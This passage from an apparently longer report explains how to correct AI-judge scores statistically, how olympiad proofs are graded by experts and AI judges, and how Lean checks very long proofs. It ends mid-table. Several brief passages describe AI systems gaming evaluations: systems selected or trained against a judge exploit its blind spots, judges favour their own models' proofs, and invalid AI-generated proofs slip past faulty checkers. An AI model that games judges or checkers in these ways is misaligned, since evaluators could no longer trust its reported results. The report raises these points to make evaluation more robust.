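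standard error = √(0.1536/100 + 0.21/1,000) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points. If the experts passed 62 of their 100 outputs, their grades alone would give √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 points. Reaching 4.2 points with experts alone would take about 135 grades. The judge has therefore saved 35 readings, worth about $2,600 at the earlier rate of $75 each.

A poor judge can make this estimate worse than the expert grades alone. If the judge had been wrong on 40 of the 100 outputs, 20 in each direction, the standard error would have been 6.5 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight:

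estimate = experts' average + weight × (judge's average on the many − judge's average on the few).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the expert grades. The best weight depends on the data and is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the experts' more closely. In the example with 16 mistakes it is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error to 3.8 points, the same as about 164 expert grades would give alone. In practice the gain is a little smaller, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same 100 grades.

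The error-rate correction also gives 62% on these data, but with a standard error of 6.0 points. It is less precise because it uses the expert sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the share of sound outputs directly. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when experts can grade a random sample of the outputs being scored.

The error-rate correction is useful when the expert grades come from an earlier batch with a different share of sound work. The judge from the earlier example, with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, made equal numbers of false passes and false fails on a batch in which 80% of outputs were sound, so its average difference from the experts was zero. On a new batch in which only 50% are sound, it passes 57.5%. Prediction-powered inference with the old grades would make no adjustment and report 57.5%, while the error-rate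 correction would recover 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. The correction still assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the judge's verdicts to be independent of the expert grades, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If the evaluator rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the experts on those 100 outputs, the judge and experts will differ less on them than on other outputs, and the correction will be too weak. The evaluator therefore needs a separate set of graded outputs for any tuning.

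### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much an AI judge can save at best. The answer depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs,

the value of *n* expert grades is at most *n* / (1 − *r*²).

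In the example with 16 mistakes, *r*² is 0.43, so 100 expert grades could never be worth more than 176.

Their main result is that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model's outputs are, *r*² can't be more than one half. Adding the judge's grades to the expert grades is then at most as good as having twice as many expert grades. The proof assumes that every output either passes or fails, that experts grade a random sample, and that the method is unbiased without relying on any information about how the judge works.

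For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 proofs right and a judge gives the right verdict on 90, there are ten faulty proofs and ten wrong verdicts. If the judge fails all ten faulty proofs, its ten mistakes must be sound proofs that it also failed. If it fails only five of the faulty proofs, passing the other five accounts for five mistakes, and the remaining five must be sound proofs that it failed. In both cases, half of the proofs it fails are sound, and experts still have to find out how many of the failed proofs are faulty.

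| Judge with 90 right verdicts out of 100 | Faulty proofs failed | Sound proofs failed | 100 expert grades are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every faulty proof | 10 | 10 | 180 |
| Catches half of them | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |

All three judges agree with the experts 90% of the time, but the last one does not reduce the number of expert grades an evaluator needs. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge will reduce that number.

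The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, for example because the judge has the correct final answer, or when the model is much weaker than the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Sampling within bands can also help, but even then the judge rarely more than doubled the value of expert grades in their tests.

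In the experiments, the savings were usually below the limit. On multiple-choice exam questions, they exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little.

The grading results in the previous section lead to a similar conclusion. In QEDBench, 100 expert grades combined with automated ones would be worth at most about 113 expert grades with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, and 148 with GPT-5.2 Pro. With the majority vote of Grayzel's three cheap judges, they would be worth about 208. The limit of two doesn't apply to that panel, because it was right on 86% of proofs when only 34% of the proofs were sound. Better judges may still be subject to the limit, because the models they grade are improving too.

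### When old measurements stop applying

Reusing an earlier measurement of a judge saves expert time, but it can be unsafe when the judge is grading a new model. If the new model's faults are harder to spot, the judge's specificity falls. In the earlier example, an evaluator who still assumes a specificity of 80% when it is now 60% would report 66.7%, 12 points above the true rate.

The error can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09,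 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

PPI++ with separate known answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 14.9-point lead was too high. In mathematics, the shared correction wrongly put Gemma clearly behind when the two models were almost equal, even though the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between the two models.

**A new type of task** has a similar effect. By this measure, the same judge scored 0.40 on Gemma's mathematics answers, compared with 0.09 in biology. Zhou and Lin tested what happens when the errors change gradually. Their panel had looked safe on claims that contradicted themselves, but it accepted 43% of false claims when all of them had altered numbers. Fresh checks with 95 true and 95 false claims triggered an alarm in nine of ten trials when only a tenth of the false claims had changed to altered numbers, but in only three of ten when the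 change was to altered names.

**Selecting or training against the judge** is the hardest to correct for. If a system makes ten attempts at a problem it can't solve and submits the first one the judge passes, a judge with 80% specificity and independent mistakes has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing a faulty attempt. Training a model to get passing grades from the judge has the same effect, because it rewards faults the judge overlooks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that agents which improve themselves in this way also need deterministic checks, which are fixed tests that don't depend on an AI model's opinion. For the final evaluation, experts should grade the outputs the system submits, and any AI judge should be one the developer didn't use in training or selection.

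A change of judge requires less new expert grading than a change in the graded model. The evaluator can run the new judge on outputs that experts have already graded, as long as those outputs still represent the work being scored. When the graded model changes, experts have to read new outputs. If the judge used to catch 80% of faulty outputs, the evaluator could treat 20 or fewer catches out of 30 faulty outputs as a warning. This would detect a fall to 60% about 82% of the time and raise a false alarm about 6% of the time. If a third of the new outputs are faulty, experts have to read about 90 to find 30 faulty ones.

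Readers need enough information to spot these problems in a published score. Fiedler recommends stating whether the score is raw or corrected and giving the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. A comparison should also state whether the models shared one set of error rates and how much the judge's quality differed between them. Readers also need to know who supplied the "correct" verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, experts scored only 15 of 54 sets of code, and an AI model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper says that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

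### A decision procedure

1. Run the judge on every output and sort the outputs into bands by its score. Draw a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, and have experts grade the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. Estimate the pass rate from the expert grades, weighting each band by its size. If the sample came from the whole pile without bands, use PPI++, and check how much the judge reduces the standard error. If it hardly does, report the expert result alone.
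3. If the only expert grades come from an earlier batch, use the error-rate correction, but first check some new outputs to see whether the error rates still hold. If they don't, or if the developer trained the system against the judge, go back to step 1.
4. Spend the remaining readings on disputed outputs, on those where a false pass would be most costly, and on a random few that every judge passed. Correct any wrong verdicts, but leave these readings out of the estimate.
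5. When comparing two systems, grade a random sample from each. If the gap is small compared with its standard error, report that the evaluation can't separate them.

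## Grading competition mathematics

Evaluators have more practice grading olympiad proofs than any other long expert work. Olympiad problems come with official solutions and marking schemes, many former contestants can grade the answers, and since 2025 several research groups have published large collections of AI proofs with human marks. Evaluators can use these collections to work out how closely experts agree, where AI judges go wrong, and how much of the grading AI judges can do.

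### How an olympiad proof gets its mark

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth 7 points each, so a perfect score is 42. Each problem has its own marking scheme and its own coordinators, mathematicians whom the host country appoints. A team's leader and deputy read their students' scripts and then meet the coordinators, who have also read them, to agree on a mark. If they can't agree, more senior coordinators step in, and the jury of team leaders makes the final decision if needed. This process is fairer to students with untidy scripts, because the leader can point out a good idea that the coordinators missed. It also keeps marks consistent, because the same small group sees every country's scripts for a problem.

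An invented problem shows how graders award points: prove that 3 is the only prime *p* for which *p*² + 2 is also prime. A full proof has five steps.

1. If *p* = 3, then *p*² + 2 = 11, which is prime. (1 point)
2. Any other prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. (1 point)
3. If *p* = 3*k* + 1, then *p*² + 2 = 9*k*² + 6*k* + 3, a multiple of 3. (2 points)
4. If *p* = 3*k* + 2, then *p*² + 2 = 9*k*² + 12*k* + 6, also a multiple of 3. (2 points)
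5. In both cases *p*² + 2 is greater than 3, and no multiple of 3 greater than 3 is prime. (1 point)

Four students make different mistakes:

| Mistake | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: step 4 ends with 3(3*k*² + 4*k* + 3), where the last number should be 2 | 6 or 7 | The result is still a multiple of 3, and nothing later depends on the wrong number |
| Missing case: the student forgets step 4 | 4 | The student loses 2 points for the case and 1 for a conclusion that no longer covers every prime |
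| Gap: "it is easy to check that *p*² + 2 is a multiple of 3" replaces steps 3 and 4 | 3 | The claim is true, but it is what the student had to prove |
| Examples only: the student tries 3, 5, 7 and 11 and stops | 1 | Only step 1 is there |

The missing case would take one line to add. A referee of a research paper might call the omission minor, since any competent reader could fill in the case, but an olympiad tests whether the student filled it in.

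A fifth student uses another route. One of the three consecutive numbers *p* − 1, *p* and *p* + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it isn't *p* if *p* is a prime other than 3. So (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1) = *p*² − 1 is a multiple of 3, and so is *p*² + 2, which is 3 more. With steps 1 and 5 added, this proof deserves 7 points, but a grader who ticked off the scheme line by line would give it 2.

Real marks tend to bunch at the two ends of the scale. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* shows that the team that came second in 2026 received 36 marks, of which 26 were 7s, five were 0 or 1, and five were 4 or 5. A grader who can tell a complete solution from an incomplete one will therefore get most olympiad marks nearly right, but deciding how many marks an incomplete solution deserves is harder.

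### From invalid proofs to full marks

In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues had experts grade AI answers to the USA olympiad, which the models attempted within hours of the problems' release. The proofs were fluent but mostly invalid, and no model scored above 30%. Four months later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). In July 2026, two Chinese systems got full marks, one from Huawei and one from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

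Different kinds of graders produced these scores. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions in 2025, while OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its own. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes unease about the arrangement. No formal rules governed AI entries, and nobody had explained what "official IMO certification" would involve. The coordinator also points out that a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero, while a company that does badly can say nothing.

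The Chinese technology site IT168 reported that Huawei's agent took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad at the organisers' special invitation (钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*). Neither 钟 nor Chen says who marked the solutions. Huawei built the agent for competitions, and it could use software for algebra and for drawing geometric figures, which students may not use. This weakens the comparison with students but doesn't make the agent's proofs any less valid.

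Other published scores come from AI judges alone. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*, an online leaderboard, has two models grade each proof against a human-written scheme and takes the lower mark. In *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave the six IMO 2026 problems to eight public models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 then graded the 48 proofs without being told which model had written each one.

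| Contest | System | Score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA olympiad 2025 | Several models | At most 30% | Experts working with Petrov and colleagues |
| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35/42 | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI | 35/42 | Three former medallists whom OpenAI chose |
| IMO 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42/42 | Chen names no grader |
| IMO 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi agent | 42/42 | 钟 names no grader |
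| USA olympiad 2026 | MiniMax M3 | 36/42 | Two AI judges, per LLM Stats |

Cline's test has two weaknesses. Both judges come from companies whose newer models were among the eight, so hiding the names may not have removed all favouritism. Cline also found faults in its own software during the first round and fixed them to give every model its best chance. Fixing faults is reasonable, but an evaluator who repeats only the low-scoring attempts afterwards will raise the scores, because some of those attempts failed by bad luck.

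### Pass or fail: the Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the human-graded collections, with 5,062 AI proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly from school-level competitions. Its thirteen judges had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it. They used the simplest scale, correct or incorrect, and gave a reason for each verdict. Each judge graded about 390 proofs on average over four weeks.

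To make that pace possible, the researchers wrote down which omissions a proof could contain and still count as correct. Four judges tried the instructions on about 300 proofs, and two judges graded roughly 35% of those to find ambiguities. Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of verdicts.

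The verdicts are less reliable than that low figure suggests. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who disagreed on 9.6% of them, usually because one judge had overlooked an error and so had no reason to flag the verdict. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the calculation used earlier for GDPval's experts would put each judge's error rate at about 5%, which means about 250 of the 5,062 labels would be wrong. The true number could be higher, because two judges who miss the same subtle error count as agreeing.

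After several hundred proofs, the judges also began to see a list of possible issues from OpenAI's o4-mini, which was told not to give a verdict. They reported that the list helped them find errors faster. To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own, before and after the lists were introduced, and found no significant difference in agreement. Other evaluators could copy this check, which takes little effort, although here the mix of problems was changing over the same weeks, which could have affected the comparison.

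As a judge, GPT-5 matched the human labels on 90.8% of proofs, about as often as a second person did. If its mistakes were independent of the errors in the labels, it would have been right about 95% of the time. It did much better than AI judges did on the university-level proofs in QEDBench, perhaps because olympiad problems need little background knowledge.

In the corpus, requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8%, but o3's by almost 30%. A test of final answers can therefore mislead, because two models with similar scores on it could differ a lot in how well they prove things.

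### What partial credit is worth, and how well people agree on it

Pass-or-fail grading gives a proof with one missing case the same mark as a blank page. Points distinguish the two, but graders agree on them less often. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, two experts marked 48 solutions and gave the same mark to only 58% of them. Their marks were within one point on 85% and within two on 94%. Ma and colleagues had five experts mark the 435 proofs in their ProofBench collection. On the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

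One response is to use fewer possible marks. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, which Google DeepMind used while preparing its 2025 IMO system. The benchmark's grading guide for proofs has four labels: correct (7 points), almost correct with minor errors (6), mostly wrong with some relevant results (1) and wrong (0). Human graders could still give any mark from 0 to 7.

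The simpler scale is easier to apply, but an AI judge that can give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 has to mark a proof worth 4 as a 1 or a 6. Grayzel's judges used this scale. All three cheap judges passed 45 proofs that a human had failed, and the human had given 32 of those a 4 or 5. So most of these false passes had made substantial progress, and the judges may have recognised this but had no suitable mark to give. An evaluator who wants a reliable pass mark should let the judge use the whole scale, or tell it which way to round.

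### Why AI judges look better on averages

Luong and colleagues built an AI judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 public models, the correlation between its average marks and the experts' was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

These figures measure how well a judge ranks systems, and they are weak evidence of how accurately it marks individual proofs. A judge's mistakes partly cancel when it averages 30 marks. A judge that gave every proof one point too many would still have a correlation of 1.

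To test how accurately AI judges mark individual proofs, Luong and colleagues released 1,000 proofs with human grades, spread about equally over the four labels. The judges had no reference solution this time. The most accurate, o3, picked the right label for 54% of the proofs, compared with about 25% for guessing. A version of Gemini Deep Think had the smallest average error, at 18.4% of the scale, or 1.3 points. A perfect judge would still have been off by 0.3 points, because the four labels don't cover marks such as 4.

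The team reviewed the AI judge's mistakes on proofs and found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional solutions. They used human grades for their main results and recommend that others have people check the judge's marks for individual proofs.

In the same human grading, Grok 4 Heavy scored 76% on the 2025 USA olympiad but 11% on newly written problems of similar style. Luong and colleagues suspect that some models had fitted too closely to known problems. Careful marking can't correct for this, because a proof reproduced from training data is still valid.

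### Where the points go wrong

Judges are usually good at recognising complete solutions but too generous to weak ones. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RefGrader* with two sets of AI solutions. They marked 90 solutions to hard IMO candidate problems on a four-step scale and noted where each error was. They also took solutions to the 2025 IMO and USA olympiad from a pool of 385 on MathArena, where human judges had marked them from 0 to 7.

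Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the problem and the solution, almost never awarded fewer than 3 points. Its mark was within one point of the human mark for 32% of the MathArena solutions, compared with 56% if every solution had been given the most common mark. It still separated the solutions that deserved 6 or 7 points from the rest quite well.

The likely reason is that a judge needs to know the way to a solution before it can say how far along it someone got. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore supplied reference solutions from an online forum and split the grading into five steps:

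1. The model groups the reference solutions by approach.
2. It finds the group closest to the solution it has to grade.
3. It breaks that reference into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors and contradictions with the reference, then awards the points.

The two best versions cut the average error on the MathArena solutions from 2.3 points to about 1.3 and raised weighted kappa from 0.36 to just over 0.7. One version gave more points to the ideas that are hardest to think of, and the other gave points for reaching intermediate results by any route. Combining the two worked less well than either alone, and averaging several runs of the simple judge didn't produce the same gain. The method needs several good solutions to each problem, which famous olympiad problems have but new ones usually don't.

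Ma and colleagues measured the separate effects of a reference solution and a marking scheme on ProofBench. Its 435 proofs are answers by three models to 145 problems from six competitions. This is how OpenAI's o3 did as a judge:

| What the judge received | Average error (points out of 7) | Average mark compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 0.92 too high |
| Also a reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 too high |
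| Also a marking scheme | 1.07 | 0.38 too low |
| Both | 0.96 | About right |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.926 | About right |

The last row is ProofGrader, the judge the team recommends. The choice of model mattered even more than the extra material. With both documents, the much weaker GPT-4o was off by 2.2 points on average. ProofGrader's mean error was 0.926 points, but more than one in five of its marks were at least two points away from the experts' mark. Two points can decide whether a student passes or whether an AI system is credited with solving a problem.

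ProofGrader still gave too much credit to some proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false. It also graded some proofs too harshly because it penalised one flaw twice, required justification for minor details, or marked down an otherwise correct proof for an early misstep.

The judge's accuracy also depended on having the same grading schemes the experts used. An AI model had written those schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. When Ma and colleagues replaced them with new ones, even from the same model and prompt, the judge's marks moved further from the experts'. A team that writes new schemes for a new contest therefore can't assume an error of 0.926 and has to measure its own.

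It was harder to tell whether judges favoured their own proofs. A judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro marked Gemini's proofs 1.4 points too high and o3's about right. But a judge based on DeepSeek-R1 also marked Gemini's proofs almost a point too high, and o3 marked them 0.3 points too high while marking its own slightly too low. Gemini's incorrect proofs may have been more persuasive than those of the other two models.

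### Choosing the best of sixteen

Partial credit also helps when a system writes many proofs and has to submit one. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. Always picking the proof with the highest expert mark would have given an average of 4.62 points. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, while those of a judge that could only mark proofs "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. When all 16 attempts fail, a pass-or-fail judge cannot distinguish the one that nearly succeeded from the rest.

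ProofGrader also beat methods that compare proofs in pairs and keep the winner. But in the Open Proof Corpus, ranking proofs against each other worked best. It raised the share of correct submissions from 26% for a single attempt to 47%, compared with 36% for ordinary selection. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since ProofGrader had reference solutions and marking schemes that a contestant would never see.

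A model that submits the best of 16 attempts can score far above its usual standard, so anyone reading an olympiad score needs to know how the submission was chosen.

### Can models grade olympiad proofs reliably?

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders and concluded that they still fall short of experts. The team took official solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad, drew a random target mark for each copy, and damaged the parts that the marking scheme rewards until the solution deserved that mark. Damaging a basic step removed more marks because later steps depended on it. Since the researchers introduced the errors themselves, they knew exactly what was wrong with each solution, which they couldn't have known in advance about a proof written by an AI system.

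No model reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, even when given a reference solution and marking scheme. The researchers chose 0.70 as the minimum because educational testing often uses it, though they acknowledge that it isn't a universal standard.

The test covers only six problems and uses damaged official solutions. These have the right structure and mostly correct text, so their errors may be harder to spot than those in a typical failed attempt. But today's strongest systems produce many nearly correct proofs, and judges will have to grade those. The result is therefore a reasonable warning about partial credit for strong models, but weaker evidence about whether judges can tell good proofs from hopeless ones.

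Checking proofs by computer would remove the need to choose a grader, but only for complete solutions, because it can't award partial credit, such as 3 points for a student's failed attempt.

### Cheap judges and unanimous votes

If the only question is whether a proof passes, price is a poor guide to quality. Grayzel compared cheap open models with expensive ones on 200 of the IMO-Bench proofs, giving each judge a reference solution:

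| Judge | Agreement with the human pass or fail | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. It scored 87.5% in its best run and averaged 85.1% over four runs, so the two models were about equally good. The expensive models were somewhat better at ranking proofs by quality. Grayzel also cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges trailed expensive ones by about 10% when they had no reference solution. A cheap judge seems to need the reference for work that a stronger model can partly do without it.

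No cheap judge was reliably the best. GPT-OSS led on the 200 proofs, and DeepSeek led when Grayzel graded all 1,000. On ProofBench, DeepSeek fell to last of the three and Gemma, which had been last, came first. An evaluator should therefore compare candidate judges on a sample of the proofs to be graded.

The effect of the voting rule carried over better. *Precision* is the share of passed proofs that are sound, and *recall* is the share of sound proofs that pass. On ProofBench, requiring all three judges to pass a proof, instead of any two, raised precision from 0.786 to 0.887 and cut recall from 0.819 to 0.585. Experts had passed 94 of the 435 proofs, so the figures translate into these counts:

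| Rule | Proofs passed | Sound | Faulty | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges | 98 | 77 | 21 | 17 |
| All three judges | 62 | 55 | 7 | 39 |

Compared with the majority rule, requiring unanimity rejects 14 more faulty proofs but also 22 more sound ones. That may be a good trade if nobody will read the passed proofs again. If experts will read every passed proof anyway, the majority rule is better, because reading 36 more proofs recovers 22 sound ones. A single model can provide much of the benefit. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS three times on the first sample and required all three runs to pass a proof, its agreement with humans was 88.8%.

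Some of the remaining disagreements are about grading rules. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which the judges' unanimous vote differed from the human's verdict, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its reasons often depended on one technical decision, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The judges hadn't seen the problem-specific marking schemes, which could settle many such questions before grading starts.

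### Two ways to ration expert readings

For the 2026 USA olympiad, MathArena had a jury of three AI models mark each proof. If their marks were close together, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, human graders decided. MathArena found that models favoured their own work, and taking the lowest mark is a sensible defence because a judge that overrates its own proof can't raise the final score. But if a judge marks a rival's proof slightly too harshly, its mark becomes the final one.

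Using the lowest of the judges' marks also lowers the scores of good proofs. If each of three judges independently takes a point off a perfect proof 20% of the time, at least one of them will do so 49% of the time. A system with six perfect proofs would then lose an average of 2.9 points out of 42, compared with 1.2 under a single judge.

The more serious weakness, common in escalation schemes, is that humans never see a faulty proof if all three models accept it. In Grayzel's test, seven of the 62 unanimous passes were faulty, though MathArena's judges may be better than the cheap models it used. The version LLM Stats describes uses two judges and always takes the lower mark, so a proof marked 7 and 0 gets 0, even though one of the marks must be badly wrong.

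Anthropic limited expert grading differently in section 8.6 of the *Claude Opus 5 system card*, the document that reports the model's tests. AI models judged 24 solutions, and experts graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had chosen beforehand. This matters because a developer who looked at the solutions first could send experts the most convincing one. Experts also read some solutions on which the AI judges agree, so this design can reveal a mistake that all the AI judges make.

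Its weakness is the small number of expert readings. If the contest had six problems, experts would have read six solutions. Even if they agreed with the AI judges on all six, the judges could be wrong on up to 39% of such solutions (the upper 95% confidence limit). Six readings are also far too few to correct the judges' average with the methods in the previous section.

A total based on a single attempt per problem can also be lucky or unlucky. Suppose a model always solves four of the problems and solves each of the other two half the time, scoring 0 when it fails. Its average score is 35, but in a single attempt at each problem it has a 25% chance of scoring 42 and a 25% chance of scoring 28. The AI-judged solutions help because they include several attempts, provided the judges recognise the failures.

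For a test this small, rationing may not be worth the trouble. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 45 minutes per reading and $100 an hour, two experts could each read all 24 solutions for a total of $3,600. Grading a leaderboard of 30 models the same way would mean reading 720 solutions and would cost $108,000, so the case for using a jury is much stronger there.

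## Checking proofs that are too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, and wrote it up as 17 million lines of Lean. At 300 lines an hour, the speed used earlier for the payroll program, one person would need about 28 working years to read it. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that nobody has read it. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages long.

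Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day, because computers had checked every step. People still had to confirm that the proof was of the right statement and that the checking programs were sound.

### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof spells out each step in terms of the basic rules of logic. In the olympiad example above, a student had to show that 9*k*² + 6*k* + 3 is a multiple of 3, which a human grader accepts at a glance. A formal proof has to supply the number 3*k*² + 2*k* + 1 and derive from the rules of algebra that three times this number is 9*k*² + 6*k* + 3. Lean can fill in routine derivations like this, but it does not accept "it is easy to check" in place of a proof.

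Lean turns the author's proof into a long chain of elementary steps, which a small program called the *kernel* checks. A false argument gains no advantage from polished writing or the author's reputation. Proofs can also build on earlier results in Mathlib, a shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

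Writing formal proofs used to be too slow for most research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes the formal version like this:

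for every even *n* above 2 there are numbers *p* and *q* such that *n* = *p* + *q* and, if *p* is prime, then *q* is prime.

This is trivial to prove with *p* = 1 and *q* = *n* − 1, because 1 isn't prime and so the condition on *q* never applies. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the author should have written "*p* is prime and *q* is prime".

A misstated theorem can also be trivially false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this one example disproves the statement. That disproof would pass a test that accepts either a proof or a disproof. Trying a few small cases, including 0 and 1, is a quick way to catch such slips.

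A proof's length is a poor guide to how hard its statement is to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's papers from October 2026 takes 199 pages to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but its formal statement has nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition. By contrast, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

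Xena argues that the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that the code proves it. If a definition had described some group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that lets in too many groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Even a careful definition may not capture the idea mathematicians care about. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4. Euler had assumed that solids have no holes, and mathematicians needed about another century to work out a proper definition. In Lean, Euler would have had to choose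 a definition at the start, but he would still have had to work out for himself which solids the theorem should cover.

Evaluation is safest when the evaluator settles the formal statement before the AI starts work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave every model the same 68 problems, all open in August 2026, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other AIs solved none. Experts have to check the 68 statements only once, however many models take the test, whereas with informal proofs they would have to read a new set for each model.

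### Hidden assumptions and faulty checkers

An *axiom* is a statement that a proof may assume without proving. A Lean author can add new axioms, including one that simply asserts the theorem, and can also leave a placeholder where a proof should be. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For an ordinary theorem, the list should contain at most three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation. The standard ones cover when two statements count as equal, how to treat equivalent objects as equal, and choosing an element from any non-empty collection.

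Someone also has to *compile* the code, which means having Lean process all of it and report any errors. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at the Fermat proof, he first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files or interfere with the checks. His computer then ran out of memory, so he finished the job on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

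The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious ones for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. According to DeMillo and Lipton, the kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. Still, nanoda's failure shows that separate checkers can share a mistake, as AI judges do.

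Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. It would also protect against a flaw in the design of Lean's logic, which every ordinary checker would share.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave their reasons for certifying the proof as answers to Xena's four questions:

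| Question | What the community did |
|---|---|
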